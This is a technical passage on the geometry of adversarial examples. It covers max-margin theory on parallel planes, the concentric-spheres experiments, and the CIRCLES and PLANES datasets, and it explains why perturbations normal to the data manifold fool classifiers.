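The network again has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Neuron j now has a bias b_j as well as a weight vector w_j, and training adjusts both of these and the output weight v_j under the logistic or exponential loss. The analysis assumes that training has converged in direction to a solution of the maximum-margin problem, the same assumption behind the objection to frozen weights. In such a solution,

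w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i a_ij x_i and b_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i a_ij,

where the sums run over the training examples. The multiplier λ_i is zero or positive and measures how much example i constrains the solution, and a_ij is 1 if neuron j is active on that example and 0 if it is not.

Multiplying by I − P removes the signal Ms, which lies in the subspace, and leaves

(I − P)w_j = v_j · Σ λ_i y_i a_ij (n_r(i) + (I − P)ω_i),

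where r(i) is the cluster of example i. On a single subspace through the origin without noise, this sum is zero. On shifted copies it is a weighted sum of cluster offsets, with opposite signs for the two classes.

For a clean point from cluster r, the normal weights add roughly v_j y_r A_jr ℓτ² to the input of neuron j, where A_jr is the sum of λ_i a_ij over the cluster's training examples. The other clusters contribute little because independent random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The added amount is almost the same for every point in the cluster, so on clean data it acts as a second bias. Haldar and colleagues call these components volatile biases because moving the input in a normal direction can change them.

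Unlike an ordinary bias, this one changes with the label. If v_j is positive, the bias raises the neuron's input on clusters of the positive class and lowers it on clusters of the negative class. The normal weights therefore help classify the data, although they carry no information about where a point lies within its plane.

### The two theorems and what they assume

The theorems require every center μ_r to have length √k and every deviation ξ to have length at most √2·ln k. They also require

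R(p + Δ + 1) < (k − Δ + 1)/10,

where p is the largest inner product between two centers, ignoring its sign, and Δ is a bound on the disturbance from deviations, offsets and noise. This condition keeps the centers nearly perpendicular, limits the number of clusters, and allows τ² to be at most of order k/d. A last assumption makes the offsets long enough to stand out from the noise.

With two clusters, the theorems require the typical normal length of an offset, √(ℓτ²), to exceed 53. The condition on the centers implies that Δ is below k/21. Since Δ is also at least 4.8·√k·ln k, the intrinsic dimension k must be above about 2.2 million. The simulations use k = 100, so they test whether the predicted trends hold outside the range that the theorems cover.

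Theorem 4.1 concerns clean accuracy. The trained network correctly classifies any new point that satisfies the same bounds, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−d/16). Raising d to widen the gap also strengthens this guarantee.

Theorem 4.2 constructs perturbations that change the predicted class. The normal one is a multiple of

u = Σ y_r n_r,

the sum of all offsets with the signs of their labels. As in the construction by Melamed and colleagues, one direction serves for all points, with the sign of the step depending on the class, but here it consists of offsets in the data instead of random starting weights. The tangent perturbation uses the centers, together with the tangent parts of the offsets, in the same way.

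The proof requires a multiple of u of order k/(bRℓτ²), where b is the fraction of clusters in the smaller class. The length of u is about √(Rℓτ²), and multiplying the two gives the upper bound on the perturbation's L2 norm, which is its ordinary length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

| Perturbation | L2 norm, at most of order | L∞ norm, at most of order |
|---|---|---|
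| Normal | k / (b√(Rℓτ²)) | k√(2 log 2ℓ) / (bℓτ) |
| Tangent | √k / (b√(R(2 + τ²))) | (√k + τ√(2 log 2k)) / (b(2 + τ²)) |

The bounds on normal perturbations hold with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows. The tangent bounds also require k to grow, because they assume that the tangent part of each offset is long. Its squared length, about kτ², is at most of order k²/d and would shrink to 0 if d grew while k stayed fixed.

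### Why the two norms behave differently

Suppose that τ² = k/d, so that an offset is about as long as a center. The L2 bound for the normal perturbation becomes

(1/b) · √(k/R) · √(d/ℓ).

Only the last factor depends on the gap, and it also appears in the bound of Melamed and colleagues. It is 1.41 when d is twice k, 1.05 when d is ten times k, and approaches 1 as d/k grows. The L2 strength therefore soon levels off, at the same order as the tangent strength. Haldar and colleagues give the limit as k/(b√R), which is larger by a factor of √k. Their value holds for offsets of length 1, which are too short to satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

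The L∞ bound keeps falling, roughly as √(log(ℓ)/ℓ). With k = 100, raising the ambient dimension from 1,000 to 100,000 reduces it almost ninefold. The perturbation stays the same length but is spread over more coordinates, and a vector of fixed length spread evenly over ℓ coordinates has entries proportional to 1/√ℓ. A viewer judging an image pixel by pixel would therefore notice less and less.

A tangent perturbation can also be spread over many coordinates. The theorem's L∞ bound for tangent perturbations does not tend to zero because it allows for a matrix M that concentrates the signal on a few coordinates. In the simulations, where M is random, the L∞ strength of tangent attacks also approached zero, as Haldar and colleagues acknowledged. The L∞ difference between the table's two rows therefore depends on how the planes are oriented relative to the pixel axes, not only on whether the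 perturbation is normal to the data.

### Whether these directions are off the manifold

The expected squared normal distance between two independent offsets is 2ℓτ². For τ² = k/d and a large ambient dimension, this is close to 2k, which is also the squared distance between two perpendicular centers of length √k. The normal directions therefore contribute about half of the squared distance between clusters. Removing the normal part of every input would reduce the typical distance between clusters from 2√k to 1.41√k. These directions carry information about the label, and a network that ignored them would have a smaller margin than it could otherwise achieve.

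The R offsets span at most R normal directions. With 10 clusters, k = 100 and d = 2,000, at most 10 of the 1,900 normal directions separate clusters, and the rest are empty. Apart from noise, the max-margin weights have no component in the empty ones. Enlarging the ambient dimension adds only empty directions. The L2 bound depends on the gap only through ℓτ², the squared length of the offsets, so doubling ℓ while halving τ² leaves the bound unchanged. For a converged network, the L2 result therefore depends on how far apart the planes are, and the number of unused dimensions has no separate effect.

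A short normal step moves a point off its plane, so "off-manifold" is accurate. A longer normal step can land on another cluster's plane, where the data are again dense and the label may be different. "Normal to the planes" describes both cases, and whether the network makes a mistake depends on the step's length.

One way to decide is to assign the perturbed point to the nearest plane. If the offsets are perpendicular and equally long, a point moved by t times u stays closer to its own plane than to any plane of the other class as long as t is below 1/2. Taking the unknown constant in the theorem as 1, the bound on t is 1 for two balanced clusters. A step of that size moves the point exactly onto the other cluster's plane, so a change of prediction would be reasonable. With 100 clusters, the bound is 0.02. The perturbed point is then 0.2 offset lengths from its own plane and 1.4 from the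 nearest plane of the other class, so changing the prediction is clearly an error.

The theorem's claim of vulnerability is therefore strongest for many clusters, which suggests that the vulnerability comes from how the network combines them. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023), whose proof Haldar and colleagues built on, supports this reading. It studies clusters with noise in all d directions, so there is no dimension gap. A network that converges to a max-margin solution generalizes well, but a single perturbation much shorter than √d changes its predictions across test points. For the same data, there is another two-layer network whose predictions change only under perturbations of order √d.

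Li, Pan and colleagues (2024, *Feature Averaging*) analyzed gradient descent itself from a small initialization, with R perpendicular cluster centers of length √d. They proved that each hidden neuron's weight vector approaches an average of the centers. The resulting network is not robust to perturbations of order √(d/R), whereas the best networks withstand perturbations of order √d. When they instead trained the network to identify individual clusters and then grouped the clusters into classes, it also withstood perturbations of order √d.

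The factor 1/√R thus appears when the codimension is zero. On parallel planes, the center of cluster r in the ambient space is Mμ_r + ζ_r, and a normal attack uses the normal part of the averaged centers. If averaging is the cause, finer labels should protect the network, while removing dimensions would still leave other places where an attacker can exploit the average.

### Simulated clusters

For their main simulation, Haldar and colleagues drew 1,000 points with k = 100 and varied the ambient dimension. The offsets had length about 1 in one version and about 10 in the other, which is the length of a center. They trained a network with 2,000 hidden neurons for 1,000 steps of full-batch gradient descent, after which it classified every training point correctly. They repeated each run ten times.

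The attacks used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that increases the loss and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds a size limit. Projecting each gradient with P or I − P restricted the attack to tangent or normal directions. Finding the smallest successful perturbation takes too much computation, so Haldar and colleagues recorded the attack strength at which accuracy fell to 10%.

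The L2 strength needed for a normal attack fell as the ambient dimension rose and then leveled off, as the theorem predicts. The tangent share of unrestricted attacks also fell, but this is weaker evidence because the tangent share of a random direction, k/d, falls too, from 50% at d = 200 to 5% at d = 2,000.

Two control runs made the frozen weights much smaller. One began with weights a hundredth of their usual size. The other used weight decay, which at the stated settings shrinks any frozen component about 150-fold over the 500 training steps. Robustness improved slightly in both, but the networks remained about as vulnerable to normal attacks. Leftover starting weights therefore cannot explain most of the effect in this simulation.

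In another simulation, Haldar and colleagues kept the ambient dimension at 2,000 and increased the intrinsic dimension k, which made the networks more robust. They attributed this to the additional information on the manifold. But the cluster centers have length about √k, so quadrupling k also doubles the distances between clusters. That wider separation would make attacks harder even if the gap between the ambient and intrinsic dimensions had no effect.

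### Gray borders and higher resolution

To widen the gap for real images, Haldar and colleagues surrounded handwritten digits with a gray border. A three-pixel border enlarges a 28 by 28 image to 34 by 34, which raises the ambient dimension from 784 to 1,156 but leaves all distances between images unchanged. They trained a small convolutional network with Adam, either for 10 epochs or until the training loss reached 0.02, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Wider borders made the networks easier to attack under both norms, though the L2 attack strength needed to fool them again leveled off. Images of clothing showed the same pattern under L∞ attacks.

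The border is identical in every image, so it doesn't separate any classes. The experiment adds empty normal directions, while the theorem relies on offsets that differ between clusters. The border could still matter in a fully connected network. In the max-margin solution, the weight from each border pixel to neuron j is half of b_j, because every border pixel has the value 0.5. The 372 pixels of a three-pixel border then contribute 93 times as much to the neuron's input as the bias itself. This contribution is a volatile bias in the strict sense, because it acts just like an ordinary bias on clean data but an attacker can change it by darkening the border.

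That calculation involves only one direction, a uniform change in the border's brightness. In a fully connected first layer, gradient descent without weight decay leaves the weights along the other border directions at their starting values. Haldar and colleagues used a convolutional network, which applies the same filters to the border and the digit, and whose final layers also grow with the image. The result confirms that adding uninformative pixels can reduce robustness, but it doesn't isolate the mechanism in the theorem.

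For photographs, they trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at resolutions of 64, 128 and 320 pixels per side, for 20 epochs and with 30 random seeds. Estimates of the intrinsic dimension hardly changed between these sizes, while the number of pixels grew 25-fold. All networks reached about 99% accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to L∞ attacks of up to 16/255. Resolution also changes how much of the scene a fixed-size filter covers, so the gap between intrinsic dimension and number of pixels is not the only difference between these networks.

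Networks trained on the same images can also differ greatly in robustness, even though the gap between the data's intrinsic and ambient dimensions is the same for all of them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) measured the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network places in a class. Across published classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, more robust networks had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Even for the most robust networks, two estimators gave about 250 and 150, compared with about 10 and 24, respectively, for the images. In these measurements, robustness tracks the gap between the dimension of the perceptual manifold and that of the data, which training can change.

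### Low-variance directions and slow training

Haldar, Xing and colleagues revised the account in October 2024, in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*. They had observed that reducing the dimension of the data, for example with principal component analysis, often fails to make classifiers robust. They redefined on-manifold directions as those in which the data have high variance, and off-manifold directions as those with low variance. Low-variance directions can still be useful for classification. In their example, wing length varies widely and separates most birds from most insects, but the smallest birds overlap with the largest insects, and only the presence of a beak tells them apart.

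In the mathematical version, each class fills a box uniformly. The boxes overlap in the k high-variance directions and are disjoint in the remaining ones. The overlap coefficient ν is the share of each class that lies where the boxes overlap in the high-variance directions. If the boxes share 90% of their width in each of 30 high-variance directions, ν is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

Gradient descent uses one step size for all weights, and the direction with the strongest curvature limits how large that step can be. Curvature grows with variance, so the largest permitted step is of order 1/σ²_on, where σ_on is the standard deviation in the on-manifold directions. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, the paper gives a convergence time in the on-manifold directions that does not depend on the variance ratio. Convergence in the off-manifold directions, where the standard deviation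 is σ_off, takes longer by a factor of (σ_on/σ_off)². If the standard deviations differ by a factor of 10, the off-manifold weights need about 100 times as many steps. Advani and Saxe had found the same link between variance and training speed in linear networks.

Slow learning of this kind is easy to overlook. A network that has learned only the on-manifold directions minimizes its loss in the common region by giving both classes equal probability, so each point there contributes a loss of log 2 and the average loss is about 0.69ν. With ν = 1%, the loss quickly falls to 0.007 and training looks finished, but the boundary still depends too little on the features that would give it a wide margin. If ν is zero, the on-manifold directions suffice and the slow directions matter little.

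The stated rate depends only on the spread within each class, so it fails for parallel planes. If one class lies exactly on the line x₂ = h and the other on x₂ = −h, x₂ has no spread within either class, and the formula gives an infinite training time. But the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on x₂ is proportional to h, so training does learn that weight. The speed depends on how large h² is relative to the variance along the lines. The mechanism applies to planes that are close together relative to their extent, and much less to the widely separated planes of the earlier model.

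Second-order optimizers avoid most of the slowdown by dividing each step by an estimate of the local curvature. Haldar and colleagues trained convolutional networks on clean images of digits and clothing for up to 1,000 epochs, using Adam either alone or with K-FAC, a curvature estimate that takes little compute. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 epochs, but accuracy under attack kept rising, and it rose faster with K-FAC. Under L∞ attacks of 0.3, the K-FAC networks reached about 80% on digits and 40% on clothing. They cite an earlier result of 3.5% on digits for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 epochs with Adam gave about 60% accuracy under attacks of 8/255, higher than the 47% they cite for a network trained on adversarial examples.

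These figures come from PGD attacks, which need a usable gradient of the loss. Over a long training run, the score of the correct class can exceed the others by so much that this gradient rounds to zero. PGD then fails even if a small successful perturbation exists. Attacks that compare the class scores directly, or search without gradients, would show how much of the improvement is real. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations within each batch, did not improve with longer training. The paper attributes this to a tendency toward equal margins on all examples instead of the largest possible margin.

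The two accounts also disagree about convergence. In the earlier theorem, a fully converged network is vulnerable in normal directions, whereas in the later paper convergence makes a network robust. Haldar and colleagues responded that the perturbations of Frei and colleagues are comparable in size to the signal, so a person could see them. The same applies to the normal perturbations of their own theorem when there are few clusters, because √(k/R) is then close to the length of a center. For many clusters the conflict remains, since the perturbation is short compared with the signal and full convergence does not remove it.

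Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, kept the later explanation and again reported large gains from extended training and second-order methods. They now describe off-manifold directions as "low-variance, nuanced features", which implies that these directions are informative.

Both accounts predict that training on adversarial examples will help. These examples surround each data point with a small ball of the full ambient dimension, so the training data vary in every normal direction. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training*, likewise linked the robustness gained from adversarial training to the off-manifold examples. On parallel planes, the network can also learn from the balls how far each cluster's label should extend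 towards the neighboring planes, which clean data do not determine.

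## Concentric spheres and circles: when the normal direction decides the label

In the parallel-plane model of Haldar and colleagues, the normal directions account for about half of the squared distance between clusters, whereas on two concentric spheres the normal direction completely determines the label. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to tell such spheres apart and searched for errors both on the spheres and between them. Their paper, *Adversarial Spheres*, is the first version of the concentric-spheres paper introduced earlier.

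### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Each data point is drawn uniformly from one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, chosen with equal probability. The label indicates which sphere the point came from. The radial direction is the only direction normal to the spheres, so there are no empty normal directions. The sphere of radius 1.15 separates the classes with the largest possible margin, 0.15.

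For d = 500, Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, so its error rate is very probably below 1.5 in 10 million. They then ran an attack in which each step raises the network's probability for the wrong class and then rescales the point to its original radius. Because the point stays on its sphere, its true label never changes, and the final point is as likely under the data distribution as the starting point.

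The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart. In the revised version of the paper, even the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. A typical data point is therefore much closer to a misclassified point than to any other data point in a large sample.

Gilmer and colleagues also searched for errors in the gap between the spheres, where there are no data. Starting from the inner sphere, the nearest point that the network assigned to the outer sphere was 0.08 away on average, at a radius of 1.07, whereas the ideal boundary is at 1.15. Based on these averages, about three quarters of the squared distance to that point is radial. The network's boundary is therefore too close to the data both along the sphere and off it, and the nearest errors off the sphere are about half as far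 away as those on it.

The effect depends on the dimension. With d = 2 and only 100 training points, the same architecture made no visible errors on either circle. The attack also found no errors on spheres of up to about 60 dimensions (about 100 in the revised version).

### A network whose gradient splits exactly

To see how such errors arise, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the ReLU with squaring. In their quadratic network, each hidden neuron squares its input, and the output is a multiple of the sum plus a constant. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the decision depends on the sign of

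f(x) = α₁x₁² + … + α_d x_d² − 1,

where a negative value means the inner sphere. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid centered at the origin.

On the inner sphere, the squares x₁², …, x_d² add up to 1, so they can serve as weights. Let m be the weighted mean of the coefficients α_i and s their weighted standard deviation. The input gradient has entries 2α_i x_i, and its inner product with x, which is the radial derivative, is 2m. The gradient's squared length is 4(m² + s²), so its tangent part has length 2s and accounts for a fraction s²/(m² + s²) of the squared length.

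Consider an example with d = 2 and coefficients 1.2 and 0.6. At the diagonal point (0.71, 0.71), both weights are 1/2, so m = 0.9 and s = 0.3. The radial derivative is 1.8 and the tangent part has length 0.6, which gives a tangent share of 10%, compared with a random baseline of 50%. The output is −0.1, so the network classifies this point correctly. At (1, 0) the output is 0.2, so the network assigns a point of the inner circle to the outer one. From the diagonal point, an adversary can reach the decision boundary by moving 0.17 along the circle or 0.05 outward.

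Since f = m − 1 on the inner sphere, the radial derivative always equals 2(f + 1). In this architecture, the outputs on the sphere therefore determine the normal slope, so good outputs guarantee a good slope. In the tilted linear classifier, the data don't determine the normal slope. The tangent part of the gradient can still be wrong here. It should be zero because the label doesn't depend on position on the sphere.

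A classifier is perfect only if every α_i lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. On the inner sphere, the largest value of f is the largest coefficient minus 1, reached on the corresponding axis, so a coefficient above 1 causes errors there. On the outer sphere, the smallest value of f is 1.69 times the smallest coefficient, minus 1, so a coefficient below 1/1.3² causes errors there.

In the two-dimensional example, the single wrong coefficient causes errors on 39% of the inner circle. In 500 dimensions, wrong coefficients can be very hard to detect, because a typical point spreads its weights over all the axes and the errors in the coefficients average out. Suppose the coefficients average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. At a random point, m is approximately Gaussian with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.03. An error on the inner sphere requires m to exceed 1, which happens at about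 one in 8 billion points. At a typical point the tangent share is 28%, far below the random baseline of 99.8%, so the gradient looks well aligned with the radius even though most coefficients are wrong.

The trained networks behaved this way. With fresh data at every step, the quadratic network with 1,000 hidden neurons reached a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues instead trained it on a fixed set of a million points, it made no errors on 20 million random points, but 394 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range, according to the text of *Adversarial Spheres* (325 in the text of the revised version). They estimated its error rate at 10⁻¹¹, using a Gaussian approximation that may be unreliable so far into the tail.

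Gilmer and colleagues initialized the network at a perfect solution, with all coefficients in the permitted range, and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose quickly, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The logistic loss falls as the network becomes more confident on typical points, and this can happen while individual coefficients drift out of range.

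A ReLU network has a further difficulty because its decision boundary consists of flat pieces. A flat piece that fits between the two spheres extends at most 0.83 from its center, so surrounding the inner sphere takes a great many pieces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used this idea to prove a lower bound on the number of regions the network must divide the input space into. For radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, the argument gives more than 10⁴⁰ regions for a network that makes no errors on either sphere. Networks of ordinary width can have that many regions, but 50 million training points can fall in only a tiny fraction of them.

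### How the error rate limits the distance to an error

Theorem 5.1 of Gilmer and colleagues explains why rare errors can be close to nearly every point. Let p be a model's accuracy on the inner sphere, with p at least 1/2. Then the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most of order

Φ⁻¹(p) / √d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The bound holds for every model, whatever its architecture or training.

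The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality: among all sets that cover a given fraction of a sphere, a cap around one pole is the farthest from the rest of the sphere on average. It is therefore enough to calculate the distance for a cap. One coordinate of a random point on the sphere is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d, so a cap that covers a fraction 1 − p of the sphere begins at a height of about Φ⁻¹(p)/√d above the equator. Most points are within a few multiples of 1/√d of the equator, so they are also close to the cap.

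| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest average distance, d = 500 | Largest average distance, d = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.01% | 0.17 | 0.017 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.31 | 0.031 |

Reducing the error rate is an inefficient way to increase the distance. For example, doubling the distance in the second row requires an error rate of about 1 in 20 trillion.

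Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with three trained architectures: the quadratic network, the ReLU network described above and an eight-layer ReLU network with over 29 million parameters. They varied the training set size and measured each network at several stages of training. In all three architectures, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for the measured error rate. The comparison covers only networks that still made enough errors to count in 100,000 samples. The attack can also miss the nearest error, which makes the measured distances somewhat too large.

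Several defenses of the time assumed that adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold, and these experiments refute that claim. They do not show that most adversarial examples for other data lie on the manifold. In this dataset, 499 of the 500 directions are tangent, and the square root in the theorem comes from the sphere's intrinsic dimension. A circle placed in 500 dimensions still has only one intrinsic dimension, so the theorem does not imply a small distance for it.

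The theorem also places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors. The classifier that compares the radius with 1.15 is optimal, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 changes its decision. This conflicts with the summary of the 2018 result in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which says that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier.

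*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a result that does cover perfect classifiers, but for a different task, in which the classes share one sphere. If the classifier assigns less than half of the sphere to a class, the other classes' regions cover more than half, and almost every point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to any set that large. Most points of the class are then either misclassified or close to the boundary, provided that the class is not concentrated in a tiny region.

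Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested that last condition on images at several resolutions. As the resolution increased, each class occupied a rapidly shrinking part of the input space, contrary to what such theorems assume, but adversarial examples still became easier to construct. They left open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is responsible.

### Too little response to the radius

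When the normal direction carries the label, a classifier can also respond too weakly to changes in that direction. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this on the same spheres. The classifier computes the length of the input from 490 of the 500 coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Its accuracy on random test points is close to 100%, because the ten missing coordinates usually contribute only about 2% of the squared length.

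An adversary can exploit the missing coordinates in two ways, each of which works from only one of the spheres. One works from the outer sphere, where the adversary moves a point along the sphere so that more of its length falls in the missing coordinates. The computed length drops below the threshold, and the prediction changes although the true label does not. This fails on the inner sphere because the computed length there never exceeds 1.

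The adversary starts with a point on the inner sphere and increases only the missing coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere. The true label changes, but the computed length and the prediction stay the same. Jacobsen and colleagues call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. The attack fails in the opposite direction because any point on the inner sphere has a computed length of at most 1, so the classifier labels it correctly.

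For a typical starting point, the invariance attack requires a step of about 0.70, more than twice the 0.3 gap between the spheres. The step on the outer sphere is about 0.47 if the threshold is midway between the typical computed lengths. Both distances are much larger than the 0.18 for the trained ReLU network. The example is therefore weak evidence about small perturbations, but it shows a limit on what the input gradient can measure. At a typical point, the radial component accounts for 98% of the squared norm of the computed length's gradient, almost the same as for the ideal classifier. The missing directions are almost entirely tangent to the sphere there, so a step along them changes the radius noticeably only if it is long enough for the sphere's curvature to matter.

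Undersized networks omit directions in the same way. A quadratic network with 1,000 hidden neurons can respond to at most 1,000 of 2,000 input dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues trained one on spheres in 2,000 dimensions and estimated its error rate at 10⁻²¹ on the inner sphere and 10⁻⁹ on the outer one. It can't be perfect, because each direction it omits has a coefficient of zero, which violates the condition on the coefficients.

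How a classifier should respond to a step in the normal direction also depends on how one measures the step's size. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that, for concentric spheres, the boundary most robust to changes of limited size per coordinate differs from the one most robust to changes of limited length. For radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions, their formula puts the first boundary within 0.033 of the inner sphere at its closest, while the second is 0.15 away. Near a coordinate axis, a classifier with ideal robustness to per-coordinate changes would therefore have less than a quarter of the possible robustness to changes in length.

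### Solving the spheres with distances between points

Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, described a method that provably solves the task with a modest number of training points. It uses the fact that distances between random points on high-dimensional spheres are almost constant:

| Pair of random points | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| Both on the inner sphere | 1.41 |
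| One on each sphere | 1.64 |
| Both on the outer sphere | 1.84 |

The method links two points if they are less than 1.49 apart, so all the inner points form one fully connected group and every outer point remains isolated. It then computes features from the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which take equal values on points in the same connected group. For a new point, the method adds the point to the graph and computes its features in the same way.

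Moving the new point by up to 0.0375, a quarter of the margin, does not change its links, because the typical distances differ from the threshold by more than that. Garg and colleagues proved that the features then take one value on the inner sphere and another on the outer sphere, except on a fraction of points that shrinks exponentially with d. This is consistent with Theorem 5.1, because when the error rate falls exponentially with d, Φ⁻¹(p) grows like √d and the bound on the distance stops shrinking.

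The same distances make a nearest-neighbor classifier fail. This classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point, but a point on the outer sphere is usually closer to the inner training points than to the other outer ones, so the classifier mislabels it. To be labeled correctly, an outer point would need an outer training point within about 28 degrees of it, as seen from the center. In 500 dimensions, that would require more than 10¹⁶⁰ random training points.

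The spectral method requires prior knowledge of the geometry, since its threshold of 1.49 comes from the known radii. It also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the distances between all pairs of points. But its success shows that a classifier can solve the two-sphere task without being fragile, so the networks' fragility comes from how they fit the data.

### Circles and planes in more dimensions

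Khoury and Hadfield-Menell objected that the training data for the 500-dimensional spheres are sparse, so errors on the manifold are unsurprising. In 2018 they built two datasets with so few intrinsic dimensions that a small sample covers the manifold densely. They then increased the codimension by adding coordinates that are always zero.

CIRCLES consists of two concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, with 1,000 random training points on each. Each point has one tangent direction and one normal direction that determines the label, which is the radial direction. All other directions are empty, so codimension 500 means 499 empty normal directions. PLANES consists of two parallel squares with sides of length 20, set 2 apart along the last coordinate. It has two tangent directions, one normal direction that determines the label, and any number of empty ones. In both datasets, the best possible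 boundary is at a distance of 1 from the data.

The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons. After standard training on CIRCLES, their robustness declined steadily as the codimension rose from 1 to 500, with both Adam and stochastic gradient descent. The added coordinates contain no information and leave all distances between data points unchanged. A classifier that ignored them would have been equally robust throughout, so the decline must come from the networks responding to empty normal directions.

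The frozen weights that Melamed and colleagues analyzed are a likely cause of the decline with either optimizer, because the circles lie in a plane through the origin aligned with the coordinate axes. However, if the starting weights have variance 1/d, the typical frozen gradient reaches 90% of its limit by codimension 10, so frozen weights would explain the decline up to codimension 10 better than the further decline up to 500.

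Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also measured the directions of the perturbations. They used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which here takes a single step of length 1 along the gradient of the loss, and recorded its angle to the normal space. An angle of less than 10 degrees corresponds to a tangent share below 3%. They concluded that adversarial perturbations on well-sampled manifolds are well aligned with the normal space. Random directions provide a baseline for this claim:

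| Codimension of CIRCLES | FGSM perturbations within 10° of the normal space | Random directions within 10° of the normal space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | 99.99% |

At codimensions 1 and 10, the perturbations are far more normal than chance. At codimension 500 they are less normal than chance, with 7% having a tangent share above 3%, compared with an average of 0.2% for a random direction. The angles also do not distinguish the radial direction from the empty ones. At codimension 1 there are no empty directions, so a high percentage of near-normal perturbations there indicates a good classifier. The evidence for harmful off-manifold sensitivity is therefore the loss of robustness, and the angles add little to it in high codimension.

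### Adversarial training and nearest neighbors

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell used adversarial training on PLANES with PGD perturbations of length up to 1, which exposes the network to the empty directions. Attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded and became easier as the codimension rose.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), summarized robustness as the average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to a maximum. Adversarial training scored 0.94 at codimension 10 and 0.87 at codimension 500.

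They attributed the decline to the volume of the tube around the manifold, where a robust classifier must be correct. Adversarial training teaches the correct label only inside a ball around each training point, and they proved that the share of the tube these balls can cover shrinks towards zero as the codimension grows. For PLANES, with 450 training points and balls of radius 1, the balls can cover at most 29% of the tube at codimension 10 and 0.7% at codimension 500, by their formula.

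The volume argument does not fully explain the experiment. In high codimension, nearly all of the tube's volume is near its outer edge. At codimension 500, half of it is more than 0.998 from the planes. Coverage by volume is therefore a poor guide to the effect of shorter perturbations. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained on 6,498 points, which put every point of the planes within 0.25 of a training point. Any perturbation of length up to 0.96 then stays inside one of the balls, whatever the codimension. Yet the denser sample improved robustness mainly in low codimension, with no notable improvement in high codimension. Much of the remaining weakness must therefore lie inside the balls, where adversarial training is supposed to prevent it.

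Another of their experiments suggests that this is because the network had partly adapted to the particular attack used in training. In a two-dimensional version of PLANES, the adversarially trained network had almost no gradient near the data, and the gradient curved into tangent directions just off the manifold. PGD, whose steps depend on the size of the gradient, made little progress towards the boundary, while FGSM and its iterated version, which ignore the gradient's size, reached it.

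A nearest-neighbor classifier, which needs no training, was perfectly robust on PLANES at every codimension and perturbation size tested. On CIRCLES it also correctly labeled essentially all the adversarial examples made for the networks, although this is a weaker test because the attack did not target it. The classifier is robust because a step e in empty normal directions adds the same amount, ‖e‖², to the squared distance from the input to every training point. The closest training point therefore stays the same, and the classifier's sensitivity to these directions is exactly zero.

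To withstand perturbations in the label-bearing direction, nearest neighbors need a dense enough sample. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a nearest-neighbor classifier is correct for all perturbations up to length ε if every point of the manifold has a training point within 2(r − ε), where r is the distance from the data to the best boundary. Their guarantee for learning from balls requires a training point within half that distance, r − ε, so on flat k-dimensional data it needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training points. That factor is 2 for PLANES, but the number of points that nearest neighbors need also grows exponentially with k. The intrinsic dimension, not the codimension, therefore explains why nearest neighbors succeed on PLANES and fail on the 499-dimensional spheres.

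The 2019 follow-up extended this advantage to networks. During training, the adversary may move an example to any point closer to the original example than to any training point of another class, instead of only within a ball. This region, based on the example's Voronoi cell, extends without limit in the empty directions. Replacing balls with these regions raised the robustness score on PLANES from 0.94 to 0.99 at codimension 10 and from 0.87 to 0.92 at codimension 500. The score still fell by 0.07 between the two codimensions, as it did with balls, so the networks were no less sensitive to the number of empty directions.

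## The hidden manifold model: networks that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere

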